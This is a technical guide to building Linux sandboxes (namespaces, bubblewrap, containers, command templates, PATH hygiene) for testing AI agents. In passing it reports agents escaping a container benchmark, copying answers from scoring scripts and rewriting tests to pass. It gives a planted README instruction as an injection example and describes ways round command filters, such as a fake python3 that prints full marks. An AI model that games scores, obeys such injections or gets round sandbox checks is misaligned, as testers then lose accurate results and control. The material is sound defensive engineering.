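# How to build and check a jailed shell for AI agent tests

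## What a jailed shell is, and the parts of Linux it is built from

A jailed shell runs an AI agent's commands inside an enclosure, called a jail here and a sandbox in many sources. A command in the jail can use the files and programs that the tester has chosen and very little else. The agent is a language model that acts by requesting tools, here mostly shell commands. A test program called the harness runs each requested command in the jail and returns the output to the model. The host is the machine on which the jail runs, including everything outside the jail. A strict jail has no network, no inherited secrets, few programs, fixed limits and a user without administrative rights. Linux supplies nearly all the parts separately, and the builder has to combine them.

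### One command, from model to jail and back

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can fix a bug in a small Python project. The project sits in one directory, called the workspace. The agent has changed a file and submitted a command to run `pytest`, a program that finds and runs a project's tests.

The model only produces text, which can include a structured request that names a tool (`bash`, say) and its argument (`pytest`). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent's loop as a short algorithm. The program around the model keeps a list of messages, passes the whole list to the model and appends the model's output. If the output is a tool call, the program parses it, runs the tool and appends the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps. The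 jail belongs at the point where the program runs the tool.

Inspect is the open-source test framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). As UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes it, a tool in Inspect is a Python function in the harness that calls a method named `exec()` to run a command in the jail. The call includes the command as a list of separate words and, optionally, a working directory, environment variables, a user and a timeout. For `pytest`, the list has one word. Inspect starts the command in the jail, waits for it to end, and returns a success flag, the normal output and the error output. The tool function passes the text to the model, which reads which tests failed.

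Inspect's built-in jails keep only the last 10 MB of each output stream by default, so the model can receive the output of a very long test run with the beginning missing and no error. Inspect may report a timeout or a refused permission to the model, which can then try something else. But a lost connection to the jail ends that test item with an error that the model never sees.

### The same command without a jail

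The harness could also run `pytest` directly, under the tester's own login, which is an ordinary setup. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes coding agents that run command-line tools with all their user's permissions. Inspect has an environment type called `local` that offers the same methods but no isolation.

`pytest` executes whatever Python code the project's test files contain, and the agent may have just written that code. Under the tester's login, the code can read the home directory, including the keys in `~/.ssh` for logging in to other machines and perhaps `.env` files with access tokens for online services. It can also write to the home directory. If the tester's shell executes `~/.zshrc` at startup, a line that a test adds to that file will run every time a new shell starts, even after the test has ended.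 The code also inherits the harness's environment variables, quite possibly including the API key to which model usage is billed. It can connect to any machine that the tester's computer can reach, including office servers, and it can list and stop the tester's other programs, including the harness.

All these programs belong to the same user, and Linux lets a user's programs do what that user may do, so none of this requires a flaw in Linux.

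The operating system has to enforce the boundary so that it covers every process, however it started. Having the harness inspect each command instead of enclosing it is not enough. NVIDIA explains that a check in the application can examine a command and its arguments before the command starts, but cannot monitor what happens once another process has taken over. In the example, the harness can inspect only one harmless-looking word.

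### Why testers want the enclosure

Preventing accidents is the most mundane reason to use a jail, and for now probably the most important. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* names accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary current concern. For example, an agent might write a cleanup step for its tests, get a path wrong and delete the tester's documents instead of a temporary directory. In a jail, the same mistake would delete only a copy of the workspace.

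Another threat is instructions planted in material the agent reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a project's README might ask AI assistants to upload the user's key directory "for diagnostics". NVIDIA lists repositories, pull requests, git histories and the instruction files of coding agents as carriers. A jail does not help the model recognise the trick, but the upload fails because there are no keys to read and no network to send them over. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as a completely untrusted component because they think it infeasible for the foreseeable future to make language models resist such manipulation. Even testers who are more hopeful about the models may want the jail, because they need protection that still works when the model misbehaves.

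The remaining reason for a jail is that the agent may try to raise its score in ways the tester did not intend. If the expected answers are on the disk, copying them is quicker than fixing the bug. In a stronger example, one model found and used a way out that the designers had not planned while UK AISI was developing SandboxEscapeBench, a set of challenges that measures whether models can break out of containers. A jail can keep the answers out of reach, but the agent can still rewrite the tests in its workspace until they pass, so the harness should score the work with its own copy of the tests.

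### Why the harness and the model connection stay outside

Inspect runs the model connection and the tools' code outside the jail and sends only commands into it. If the whole agent program ran inside, the jail would need a network connection to the model provider and a key to pay for the model, and a command could then use both. The harness also holds the expected answers, the log and the timer that ends a command when its time is up. A command that could reach those could change its own result. UK AISI notes that, with this separation, everything that happens inside the jail is something Inspect has explicitly allowed and started.

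Tool functions stay in the harness even when a tester asks for a sandbox. Inspect's setting for turning off the jail's network applies only to processes in the container, and UK AISI warns that code in custom tools may still access the internet from the harness. The same is true of Inspect's web search tool. So a tester who writes a "fetch this page" function and gives it to the agent has given it internet access again, even if the jail has no network. The safest tool functions only check the arguments, pass them to `exec()`, and return the text.

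The harness also has to process the output of each command, which a hostile program may have written. UK AISI says that agents in the jail might one day use injection attacks to reach Inspect's Python code, and it is considering defences. The harness should therefore store and forward output, but never execute it or paste it into a command on the host.

### What a running command is made of

Six ordinary parts of Linux explain what `pytest` could reach under the tester's login. The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages all of them.

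A *process* is a running program with its own memory. Each program that `pytest` starts runs as another process. Two processes can open the same files even though their memory is separate.

A *user ID* is a number that the kernel attaches to each process and compares with a file's owner and permissions when the process tries to open it. *Jails*, a 2000 paper by Kamp and Watson on the FreeBSD operating system, explains that in traditional Unix a process with user ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator, and passes every access check. The user ID does not distinguish between programs run by the same person, which is why `pytest` could read the tester's keys.

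An *environment variable* is a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts. A process normally gets a copy of all its parent's variables. Variables have no access control of their own, so nobody can mark one as secret from child programs.

A *system call* is a request from a process to the kernel, for instance to open a file, start a program or make a connection. A process uses system calls for nearly everything it does to the outside world. Controls on these calls can't restrict calculation in the process's own memory, because that calculation doesn't use system calls.

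A *file descriptor* is a small number that a process uses to refer to an open file, pipe or connection, and a child process can inherit it. It still works if the process can no longer reach the file by its path, because the kernel checks permission when it opens the file.

A *mount* attaches a file system at a point in the directory tree, and a *bind mount* attaches a directory or file that already exists on the host. Unless the bind mount is read-only, anything the command writes through it changes the original, because no copy is made.

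### What Linux offers to confine it

The central tool is the namespace. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* defines it as a wrapper around a global resource that makes it appear to the processes inside that they have their own instance of that resource. Linux has eight types of namespace. A jail relies mainly on four of them, and the others cover resources such as the host name, the clocks, and channels for messages between processes.

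- A network namespace gives its processes their own network devices, addresses and ports, and a fresh one contains only the loopback device, through which programs on one machine talk to each other. It does not close a socket file (a connection point that appears in the directory tree) if a mount brings one in from the host.
- A mount namespace gives its processes their own directory tree, in which the tester's home directory can simply be absent. It does not hide anything by itself, since it begins as a copy of the existing mounts and somebody has to build a smaller tree.
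- A process namespace, PID namespace in the manuals, has its own process numbers, and its members cannot address any process outside. It does not limit how many processes the command may start.
- A user namespace lets a process have user ID 0 inside and an ordinary, powerless ID outside. It does not extend that inner root's power to resources that no namespace covers: Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* gives setting the system clock, loading kernel modules and creating devices as examples, and the kernel reserves those for privileged processes in the host's original user namespace.

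A *cgroup*, short for control group, limits how much memory or processor time a group of processes may use in total, or how many processes the group may contain. This keeps a runaway test from freezing the host, but it does not hide or forbid anything, so the test can still read every file it could read before.

Linux divides the power of root into separate privileges called *capabilities*, so a process can be allowed to set the clock without being allowed to load kernel modules. These privileges are less separate than their names suggest. Kamp and Watson give the example of a backup program that is allowed to read any file. It can read every user's keys, and can use them to become any user. A jail with no capabilities is therefore much easier to reason about than one with a few well-chosen ones.

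A *seccomp filter* makes the kernel refuse chosen system calls, and the process cannot remove the filter. The filter can check only a call's number and raw argument values. This is enough to forbid mounting altogether, but the filter cannot permit one file and refuse another, because a file name reaches it only as an address in memory.

On Unix, starting a program can give the new process more privileges than its parent had. This happens with `sudo` and other setuid programs, which run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, Linux has had a flag to prevent this, *no_new_privs*, since version 3.5. Once a process has the flag, no program it starts can gain extra privileges this way. The flag does not remove privileges the process already holds. An attacker could also still try to compromise a program that runs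 without the flag, as noted in a copy of the same text on the site of TOMOYO, a Linux security project.

*Landlock* lets a process restrict itself and its children to files under declared paths. NVIDIA uses it in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, to stop an agent from reading or executing programs elsewhere on the disk. Landlock does not build a separate directory tree, so it blocks access to the other files without hiding them.

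METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that an agent can still be root in its container under the "strict" isolation level of METR's test system. But root keeps only a few of its usual powers there, and no program can gain privileges it did not start with. What the agent can do therefore depends on the capabilities and namespaces, and seeing the word "root" on its screen is little guide to them.

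### From chroot to bubblewrap

The oldest of these techniques, the system call `chroot`, changes only a process's root directory, so that a path like `/etc/passwd` leads to a file inside the new root. Klara Systems, a FreeBSD consultancy, follows the developer Warner Losh in tracing `chroot` to the 7th Edition of Unix in 1979, though an often-repeated story says Bill Joy created it to test a build of 4.2BSD. It was not meant for security, but administrators used it that way, for example when offering public file downloads. In 1991 the AT&T researcher Bill Cheswick built what he called a chroot "Jail" to watch an intruder at work, which according to Klara Systems was the first use of the word "jail" in computing.

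If `pytest` ran after only a `chroot` into the workspace, the tester's home directory would no longer be visible to it, but very little else would change. The network would work as before, and the process could still observe and interfere with processes outside, which is the gap that Kamp and Watson set out to close. File descriptors opened before the change would still give access to files outside the tree, and a process with root's powers could escape. According to the Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, the call changes only one part of how the kernel looks up paths and is not intended for any security purpose.

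In the late 1990s, Derrick Woolworth ran a web hosting company whose customers needed different versions of the same server software, so he had to keep many nearly idle machines. He paid Poul-Henning Kamp to develop a way of dividing one machine, which became the jails in FreeBSD 4. A jail kept the changed root directory and blocked the known ways out of it. It also tied its processes to a single network address, hid all outside processes from them, and restricted what root could do inside. Kamp and Watson count roughly 260 places in the kernel that checked for root, and they let a jailed root through at about 35 of them. The other checks refused a jailed root by default, as would any that developers added later. The design did not include limits on processor time.

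Kamp and Watson chose to partition the system rather than divide root's privileges more finely because they feared complexity. They argued that administrators who face too many settings either leave the system open or trust security that isn't there. Linux has both approaches, namespaces for partition and capabilities for division, and the builder chooses each separately. FreeBSD creates a jail with one call, but a Linux program requests each type of namespace with its own flag, and any resource whose namespace the builder forgets to request stays shared with the host. Such an omission could give the builder the false confidence that worried Kamp and Watson.

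Container tools such as Docker start a group of processes from a packaged file system in its own namespaces, and do most of the setup for the user. But they were built for administrators, and Bubblewrap's documentation warns that an ordinary user with access to such tools can easily use them to gain full root rights on the host. Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary user can create a user namespace without any privilege, and then create the other kinds of namespace inside it. Several distributions restricted this for years, partly because it had introduced security holes, including one in 2016 that let local users become root.

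Bubblewrap, a small program run as `bwrap`, dates from that period. Its repository was created in February 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its code descends from an older tool, linux-user-chroot, by way of xdg-app. Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications, uses Bubblewrap to confine them. Bubblewrap starts one command in a new mount namespace with an empty root directory in memory, and the caller adds the files the command should see. It always sets no_new_privs. The other namespaces are optional, as Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* notes, except that a caller who is not root needs the user namespace.

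Bubblewrap's maintainers say that it is not a ready-made sandbox and that its level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. Their introductory example, which they label incomplete, mounts the host's programs read-only, creates a process namespace and starts a shell. It doesn't request a network namespace, so the shell has the host's full network connection. Someone who copied the example for an agent test would have a jail that looks convincing from the inside but lets the agent reach the internet.

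The table pairs each part of a strict jail with the feature that enforces it. In two rows, the kernel enforces nothing unless the harness does part of the work.

| Part of the jail | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| No network | Network namespace with only a loopback device |
| Only the workspace and chosen host files | Mount namespace with bind mounts, read-only where possible; Landlock as a second check |
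| Few programs | Mount namespace that contains only the chosen program directories |
| No view of other processes | Process namespace |
| Unprivileged user | User ID other than 0, user namespace, no capabilities |
| No way to gain privileges | no_new_privs flag |
| Fewer kernel functions within reach | Seccomp filter |
| Limits on memory, processor time and number of processes | Cgroup |
| No inherited secrets | The harness, which passes a fresh environment and closes its own file descriptors |
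| Limits on running time and output | The harness, which ends the command and cuts the output |

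## Deciding what the agent may run: fixed command templates, free shell and PATH

The builder first decides what the agent may ask the harness to run. With a free shell, the agent writes any command line and a shell inside the jail runs it. With command templates, the tester fixes each command in advance, and the agent can only fill in a few parameters, such as a directory name, which the harness checks. Some tools accept free command lines but first compare the text with a list of patterns. The choice affects how much can go wrong by accident and what the test measures, but in most cases the jail has to be just as strict either way.

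### What a shell does to a line of text

A shell is a program that reads text and runs the commands in it. Suppose an agent wants to collect the TODO notes from a project's Python files and sends this line:

```
grep -n TODO *.py | sort > ~/todo.txt
```

GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page in the manual of the common Linux shell Bash, lists what happens next. Bash breaks the line into words and operators, such as `|` and `>`, and parses them into two commands, with the output of `grep` going to `sort`. Then it performs expansions, replacing `*.py` with the names of the Python files in the current directory and `~` with the path of the home directory. Next it handles the redirection by opening `todo.txt` for the output of `sort`. It starts the programs only after these steps. If the directory contains `app.py` and `db.py`, `grep` receives the arguments `-n`, `TODO`, `app.py` and `db.py`, without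 the `*` or the `|`.

*Building blocks*, a chapter of an introductory guide to Bash, lists seven kinds of expansion. The most worrying is command substitution, in which Bash runs the text inside `$(...)` as a command and inserts its output into the line. A line can also chain several commands with `;`, `&&`, `||` or a line break.

All of these characters keep their meaning if they reach the shell inside a parameter, so a parameter can carry an extra command, which programmers call command injection. Suppose a harness builds its command by joining `ls` and a directory name from the model. If the name is `notes; date`, the shell lists the directory `notes` and then runs `date`. The model could put any other command in place of `date`.

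The harness can avoid the problem by leaving out the shell. A Linux program can start another program by giving the kernel the path of its file and a list of arguments, each a separate string. The kernel passes the strings on unchanged. Given `["/usr/bin/ls", "notes; date"]`, `ls` looks for a single directory named `notes; date` and reports that there is none. The harness author therefore avoids quoting and escaping, which are easy to get wrong.

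A list gives no such protection if its first item is a shell. With `["bash", "-c", text]`, Bash does everything described above to `text`. A harness uses this form to offer a free shell, but a template should not use it.

### A value that begins with a dash

UK AISI's documentation for Inspect shows how to write a tool named `list_files`, which takes a directory name from the model and passes `["ls", dir]` to the jail. If the model passes `notes; date`, nothing bad happens, because `ls` treats the whole string as one name. But if the model passes `-R`, `ls` treats it as an option and lists the current directory with everything below it. The kernel passes arguments to a program as plain strings, and the program's own code determines which are options. Nearly all programs identify options by a leading dash.

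This is argument injection, listed as CWE-88 in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. It does little harm in UK AISI's example, which is there to show how a tool reaches the jail, because `ls` has no dangerous options. Other programs do, and Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, mentions two: `find` has options that delete files or run commands, and `git` has an option that can make it run a program the caller names.

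Most Unix programs treat `--` as the end of the options and everything after it as an ordinary argument. With `["ls", "--", dir]`, `ls` therefore treats the value `-R` as a directory name. Putting `./` in front of a file path has the same effect and also works with programs such as `find` that don't handle `--` in the usual way. Neither measure otherwise checks the value, so the agent can still pass `/etc` after `--`.

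Harmless values can cause trouble here too. An agent working on a command-line program may need to search its source for `--verbose`, and a carelessly written search tool will treat that text as an option and return an "unrecognized option" error.

### Templates for three operations

The Python code below builds argument lists for commands that list files, run one test file and search for a word. The program paths fit the official Python image on Debian 12 with `pytest` installed, and other systems may need different ones.

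```python
import re
from inspect_ai.tool import ToolError

def check(value, pattern):
    if (not isinstance(value, str) or len(value) > 200
            or not re.fullmatch(pattern, value)):
        raise ToolError("This value is not allowed here.")

def list_files(directory):
    check(directory, r"\.|[A-Za-z0-9_][A-Za-z0-9_/-]*")
    return ["/usr/bin/ls", "-la", "--", directory]

def run_test_file(path):
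    check(path, r"tests/[A-Za-z0-9_/]+\.py")
    return ["/usr/local/bin/pytest", "-q", "--", path]

def search_word(word):
    check(word, r"[^\x00-\x1f\x7f]+")
    return ["/usr/bin/grep", "-rnwF", "-e", word, "--", "."]
```

Each parameter must be a string of at most 200 characters, and the whole string must match the parameter's pattern. The harness runs the resulting list in the jail, with the workspace as the working directory.

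For `list_files`, the pattern allows either a single dot, meaning the workspace itself, or a name that begins with a letter, a digit or an underscore. This excludes names with a leading dash or slash. The pattern also allows no dots inside a longer name, which excludes `..`, the parent directory, but also stops the agent from listing a directory called `v1.2`. A tester whose project has such a directory would need to loosen the pattern. The check doesn't cover symbolic links, which are files that point to another path, so an agent that can write to the workspace can create a link that leads out of it. The harness can't reliably catch this because the link could change between the check and the command, so the jail has to ensure that such a link can't reach anything worth reading.

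For `run_test_file`, the path has to start with `tests/` and end with `.py`. This check matters more than it did for `ls`, because `pytest` has options that load a plugin or select another configuration file. Recent versions also read more arguments from a file if a value starts with `@`, which a check for dashes alone would miss. The `--` is a second barrier, and it is worth testing with the installed version because each program parses its own arguments. If the tester knows all the test files in advance, a fixed list of names is better than any pattern.

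The search has to accept almost any text that can appear in source code. The template therefore uses `-e`, which tells `grep` that the next item is the text to look for, even if it begins with a dash. `-F` makes `grep` take that text literally instead of as a search pattern, `-w` restricts matches to whole words, `-r` searches the whole workspace and `-n` adds line numbers. The check excludes line breaks and other control characters, since `grep` would treat a line break as a separator between two search texts. The `--` has no effect while the directory is fixed as `.`, but if someone later makes the directory a parameter, it will keep `grep` from reading a name that begins with a dash as an option.

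The harness must also interpret the command's result correctly. UK AISI's `list_files` returns standard output if the command succeeds, and otherwise raises an error containing only standard error. This works for `ls`, but `grep` exits with status 1 when it finds nothing, and `pytest` does the same when a test fails, with its report in standard output. If a tester copied the example for these programs, the model would get an empty error message in both cases, and wouldn't see which `pytest` test had failed.

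### Matching the text of a command

Developers can avoid the work of writing templates by accepting free command lines and checking them against a list of permitted patterns. Claude Code's permission rules are a good example to study because Anthropic has put a lot of effort into them and documents where they fail.

A rule such as `Bash(npm test *)`, where the star stands for any text, lets Claude Code run matching commands without asking the user. Other rules can forbid commands or require confirmation. Claude Code splits a compound command at its operators and requires permission for every part. It also removes wrappers such as `timeout 30` before it compares the text. If it can't parse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user.

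The same command can still be written in many ways. A rule that forbids `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule meant to allow `curl` only for GitHub addresses fails to match if an option comes before the address or the address is in a variable. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain arguments "fragile" and says that a rule against a program "isn't a security boundary around the program". For restrictions that must hold, it refers users to the sandbox that the operating system enforces.

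The filter checks the command before the shell expands it, so the text may be incomplete. In `find *`, the shell replaces the star with file names, and one of those files could be named `-delete`. Claude Code therefore asks for confirmation when `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` appears with an unquoted star.

A more serious problem is that the same command text can have different effects. `make test` runs whatever the Makefile contains, and the agent may have just edited the Makefile. Claude Code lets users list commands that should run outside its sandbox. Anthropic warns in the documentation that if a pattern in this list covers an interpreter, a script in the working directory or a tool that acts on a file there, Claude can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox. A variable set in front of a command, as in `FOO=bar npm test`, can also change which program runs.

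With a template, the harness builds the command itself, so it never has to recognise the many ways a program can be spelled in free text. But if the template runs `make`, it will still run whatever commands the Makefile contains for that target.

Filters are still useful to someone who sits beside a coding agent and wants fewer confirmation prompts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in its coding agent, Codex, the sandbox determines what a command can technically do, while the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In its strictest approval mode, Codex runs only known-safe read operations without asking, and even some Git options need approval because they can run other programs. In an unattended test, nobody is there to approve commands, so a filter can only allow or refuse them. It is more useful for flagging commands in the log, where a match on `curl`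 shows the tester that the agent tried to reach the network.

### Running the tests means running the agent's code

The `pytest` template fixes the program and restricts the path to one directory, but the agent may have written the test files there. Even if the template only allows test files that the agent can't edit, those tests import the project's own code, which the agent has to edit to fix the bug. `pytest` also executes any `conftest.py` on the path to the requested file before running that file. It takes additional options from the project's configuration file too, so the agent can change options that the template seemed to fix.

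Compilers, package managers and build tools pose the same problem, and so do some commands that appear to be read-only. Claude Code asks for confirmation before it runs `git` in a directory it has just changed to, because Git can run that directory's hooks, which are scripts triggered by certain events. Codex keeps the `.git` directory read-only even in a workspace where the agent may change other files.

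A set of templates limits the agent to the listed operations if no template executes or interprets a file that the agent can change. `list_files` and `search_word` meet this condition. If the set contains both a tool for writing files and `run_test_file`, the agent can do nearly everything it could do with a free shell, though less conveniently, so the jail has to be equally strict. Even a set that meets the condition needs a jail, because the checks may contain a mistake and `grep` can still read any file it can reach.

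### PATH and the programs in the image

The templates use full paths such as `/usr/bin/ls`, whereas UK AISI's example uses the bare name `ls`. The file for a bare name is found through PATH, an environment variable that contains a list of directories to search, separated by colons.

GNU's *Command Search and Execution* gives the order in which Bash looks for a command. Bash first tries shell functions (commands that a script has defined), then its built-in commands. It then searches the directories in PATH from left to right and takes the first executable file with the right name, caching its location to avoid repeating the search. If it finds nothing, it normally returns exit status 127, which lets the harness recognise a missing program. If the name contains a slash, Bash skips the search and starts that file. Starting a program without a shell may still involve a PATH search, because the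 usual library functions for starting programs also look up bare names there.

A short PATH prevents accidents, but it only controls where the shell searches for programs, not whether the agent has permission to run them. If PATH contains only `/usr/bin`, and the command-line client for a cloud service is in `/opt/cloud/bin`, a script that calls the client by name will fail with a clear message. But an agent that writes out the full path can still start the client, and any command can change PATH for itself and its children.

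The agent should not be able to write to any directory in PATH. If it can write to one that comes before the directory holding the real `python3`, it can put its own file called `python3` there, and every later command that calls `python3` will run the agent's file instead. This matters most for commands started by other people's code in the same jail, since the agent can already run its own code. For example, if the harness scores the work at the end by running `python3 score.py` in the jail, the agent's `python3` could print full marks. Anthropic gives a related warning that if users switch off Claude Code's file restrictions, a command can plant programs in PATH and use them to widen its own access on the next run.

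Such directories can get into PATH through an empty entry, for example from a stray colon at the end. An empty entry means the current directory, which is usually the workspace. Python projects also often keep their programs in `.venv/bin` inside the workspace, and activating that environment puts this directory at the front of PATH. The tester can install the environment elsewhere and make it read-only. Python also has its own search path for modules. `python3 -m pytest` normally looks in the working directory first, so a file named `pytest.py` in the workspace would run in place of the real program. The template above therefore starts `/usr/local/bin/pytest` directly.

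Bash also has a restricted mode, `rbash`, which blocks `cd`, changes to PATH and command names that contain a slash. These restrictions apply only to that one shell. According to GNU, when a restricted shell runs a shell script, it turns the restrictions off in the shell that executes the script. Other programs aren't restricted either, so an agent can get around `rbash` with a single permitted program that can start others, such as Python or a text editor. GNU advises administrators to allow only a few verified commands in PATH, forbid shell scripts and start the user in a directory without write access, but these limits rule out most coding tasks. GNU also says that modern systems offer more secure options, such as jails and containers.

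Leaving a program out of the jail's file system is stronger than leaving it out of PATH, because a program outside PATH can still be run by its full path. If the tester provides no configuration, Inspect's Docker jail uses the image `python:3.12-bookworm`, which contains compilers, Git and `curl` as well as Python. A tester can start from a smaller image and add what the task needs, but Inspect needs `/bin/sh`, `timeout` and `tar` inside a Docker jail to read files out of it. UK AISI points out that a name like `python:3.12-bookworm` can refer to a different image after an update. Pinning the image by its digest, a checksum of its contents, keeps the set of programs from changing between runs of the same test.

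Removing programs achieves less if an interpreter remains. An agent with Python can write a replacement for `curl` in a few lines, and it will work unless the jail has no network. A small image still reduces accidents and contains fewer privileged programs, but a tester who needs Python in the jail should assume that the agent can do anything the kernel allows its user account to do.

### What a narrow tool set does to the measurement

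The best argument for a free shell is that many tests measure open-ended work, for which nobody can list the commands in advance. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) built ShellOps, a collection of 1,624 such tasks, plus 150 harder ones. The agent must find information in a set of files or edit them. A program scores its answer or the files it leaves behind, so any sequence of shell commands that produces the right result counts. A free shell also makes it easier to compare models. SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, has a separate ranking in which every model works with Bash alone and the same minimal harness, so that differences in tools don't obscure differences between models.

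*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the interface matters by giving Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two sets of office tasks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. Some agents had only typed tools, which are functions with named parameters, much like templates. Others had only a shell, or a shell and the typed tools together. A fourth group had a shell and could save the tools they wrote and reuse them in later tasks. A fifth used programmatic tool calling, in which the agent wrote small programs that could act only by calling the typed tools.

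Average scores in percent:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell and saved tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

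Across both models, the shell alone beat the typed tools by 24.6 percentage points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and by 6.2 points on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). Adding typed tools to the shell made no detectable difference. The shell also used fewer tokens. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 used 264,000 tokens per task with the shell and 945,000 with typed tools.

One possible reason, based on the logs, is that about 94% of the calls in the shell-only runs on TheAgentCompany, and 96% on APEX-Agents, used some feature of the shell's language, such as a pipe, a loop or several lines. Agents that could save their own tools also wrote some that had no direct counterpart in the catalogue, including one that recognises text in scanned PDF files.

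Some of the larger gap, 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany, may reflect what the tool catalogue left out. That benchmark came without typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which cover the services the tasks need but less than the shell can reach. On APEX-Agents, where they used the benchmark's own 20 tools, the gap was only a quarter as large, though the tasks also differ, and the shell helped most in software engineering. Another reason for caution is that most of the team works at Microsoft, which sells agents with a shell. Still, most testers will also have an incomplete catalogue, since they too must guess in advance what an agent will need.

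Even the form of a command can change a score. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested six models in three simulated environments, offering the same actions either as structured tool calls or as text commands. The tool calls followed the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, and the text commands had no real shell behind them. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with text commands and 20.1 with tool calls. In WebShop, a shopping task, it scored slightly higher with tool calls, 64.4 against 59.5. Four of the six models were small Qwen3 models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest models. Still, a tester who compares two models should at least give both the same tools with the same descriptions.

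Giving an agent a shell can also lower its score. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents on 184 tasks in a graphical desktop. Adding a shell lowered the score of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, by 13.2 points. GPT-5.5 lost about 24 points in a preliminary run, until its instructions explained how to combine the shell with the desktop. Agents tended to work out an answer in the shell and stop without carrying out the requested steps on the desktop.

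Shortcuts like this can also give an agent a score it hasn't earned. While developing their study, Mak and colleagues saw agents with a shell take answers from the scoring scripts in TheAgentCompany's public repository. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The team blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report. *MCPWorld* (2025), a test suite for agents that use applications, deliberately allows shortcuts through the shell, and agents sometimes reached the goal without passing the intermediate steps it checks.

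An agent given both a shell and purpose-built tools may ignore the tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that only 6 of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. A test that depends on the agent using certain tools must therefore leave out the shell.

### A rule for choosing

The choice between a free shell and command templates should depend on what the test measures. If it measures open-ended work, such as fixing a bug or analysing a folder of documents, the agent should get a free shell and nothing else, inside a strict jail. Templates are better if the test measures a decision that needs only a few operations, such as whether the agent opens a file marked confidential while looking for something else. The agent then only needs to list, search and read files, the log is easy to evaluate, and a mistake in the jail's configuration will do less damage.

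Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where the operator can isolate arbitrary code, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue of tools. Programmatic tool calling still runs the agent's programs in an interpreter, which should also be jailed.

If any template runs files that the agent can edit, the tester should build the jail as though the agent had a free shell. If the jail isn't good enough for a free shell, the tester should remove that template or improve the jail, because filtering the command text won't make up for the jail's weaknesses.

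## Choosing between bubblewrap, a container and a virtual machine

A command affects the outside world almost entirely through system calls, so the choice of isolation depends on what separates the command from the host's kernel. With bubblewrap or an ordinary container, the command's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, which applies the jail's rules to them. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a program that answers most of the calls itself. A microVM, a small virtual machine started for one job, gives the command its own kernel.

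The host's kernel enforces nearly all the other parts of the jail. Namespaces, capabilities and user IDs are records in its memory, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to change them. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape from an ordinary container.

A separate kernel doesn't protect files that the tester mounts by mistake. If the tester shares their home directory with a microVM, the agent can read the keys stored there, just as it could in a container with the same mount. In a harmless test, such a mistake is more likely than an attack on the kernel, so a simple tool that the builder understands may be the safer choice.

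### Starting a command with bubblewrap

Suppose the harness calls `bwrap` with a list of arguments that ends in `pytest`. Bubblewrap runs as an ordinary program under the tester's login and does the following:

1. It asks the kernel for a child process with a new mount namespace and whichever other namespaces the arguments request.
2. In the child, it creates an empty file system in memory and attaches the listed host directories, in the order of the arguments.
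3. It makes this tree the root directory and detaches the old one, so that no path leads to the host's other files.
4. It gives up the capabilities it needed for mounting, loads a seccomp filter if the caller supplied one, and starts `pytest`.

Bubblewrap needs user namespaces, but no image, background service or root login. When a command such as `pytest` ends, the kernel removes the namespaces, and only the changes to the workspace remain. Codex uses bubblewrap on Linux. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts user namespaces, so OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends loading a security profile that lets `bwrap` create them, rather than lifting the restriction for every program.

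Bubblewrap's security policy is set entirely by the arguments passed to it. It doesn't limit memory or processor time, so the harness should start `bwrap` inside a cgroup that does.

### Starting a container with Docker

To start a container, the `docker` command sends a request through a socket file to the Docker daemon, a background service that normally runs as root. The daemon looks up the image, which consists of read-only layers, and puts an empty writable layer on top. It then passes the job to another service, containerd, which calls a small program named runc.

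runc creates the namespaces, puts the new process in a cgroup and switches to the image's file tree. It then drops most of root's capabilities, loads Docker's standard seccomp filter and starts the command. After that, `pytest` is a normal process on the host, and each file it opens means a system call to the host's kernel. Docker's daemon is not involved in those calls.

A harness usually starts one container for each test item and runs all of the agent's commands in it, as Inspect does. Background programs and files in `/tmp` therefore persist between commands. A harness that calls `bwrap` for each command builds a new sandbox around the same workspace, so only the workspace carries over. This suits single commands, but it makes it harder for the agent to start a server with one command and query it with another.

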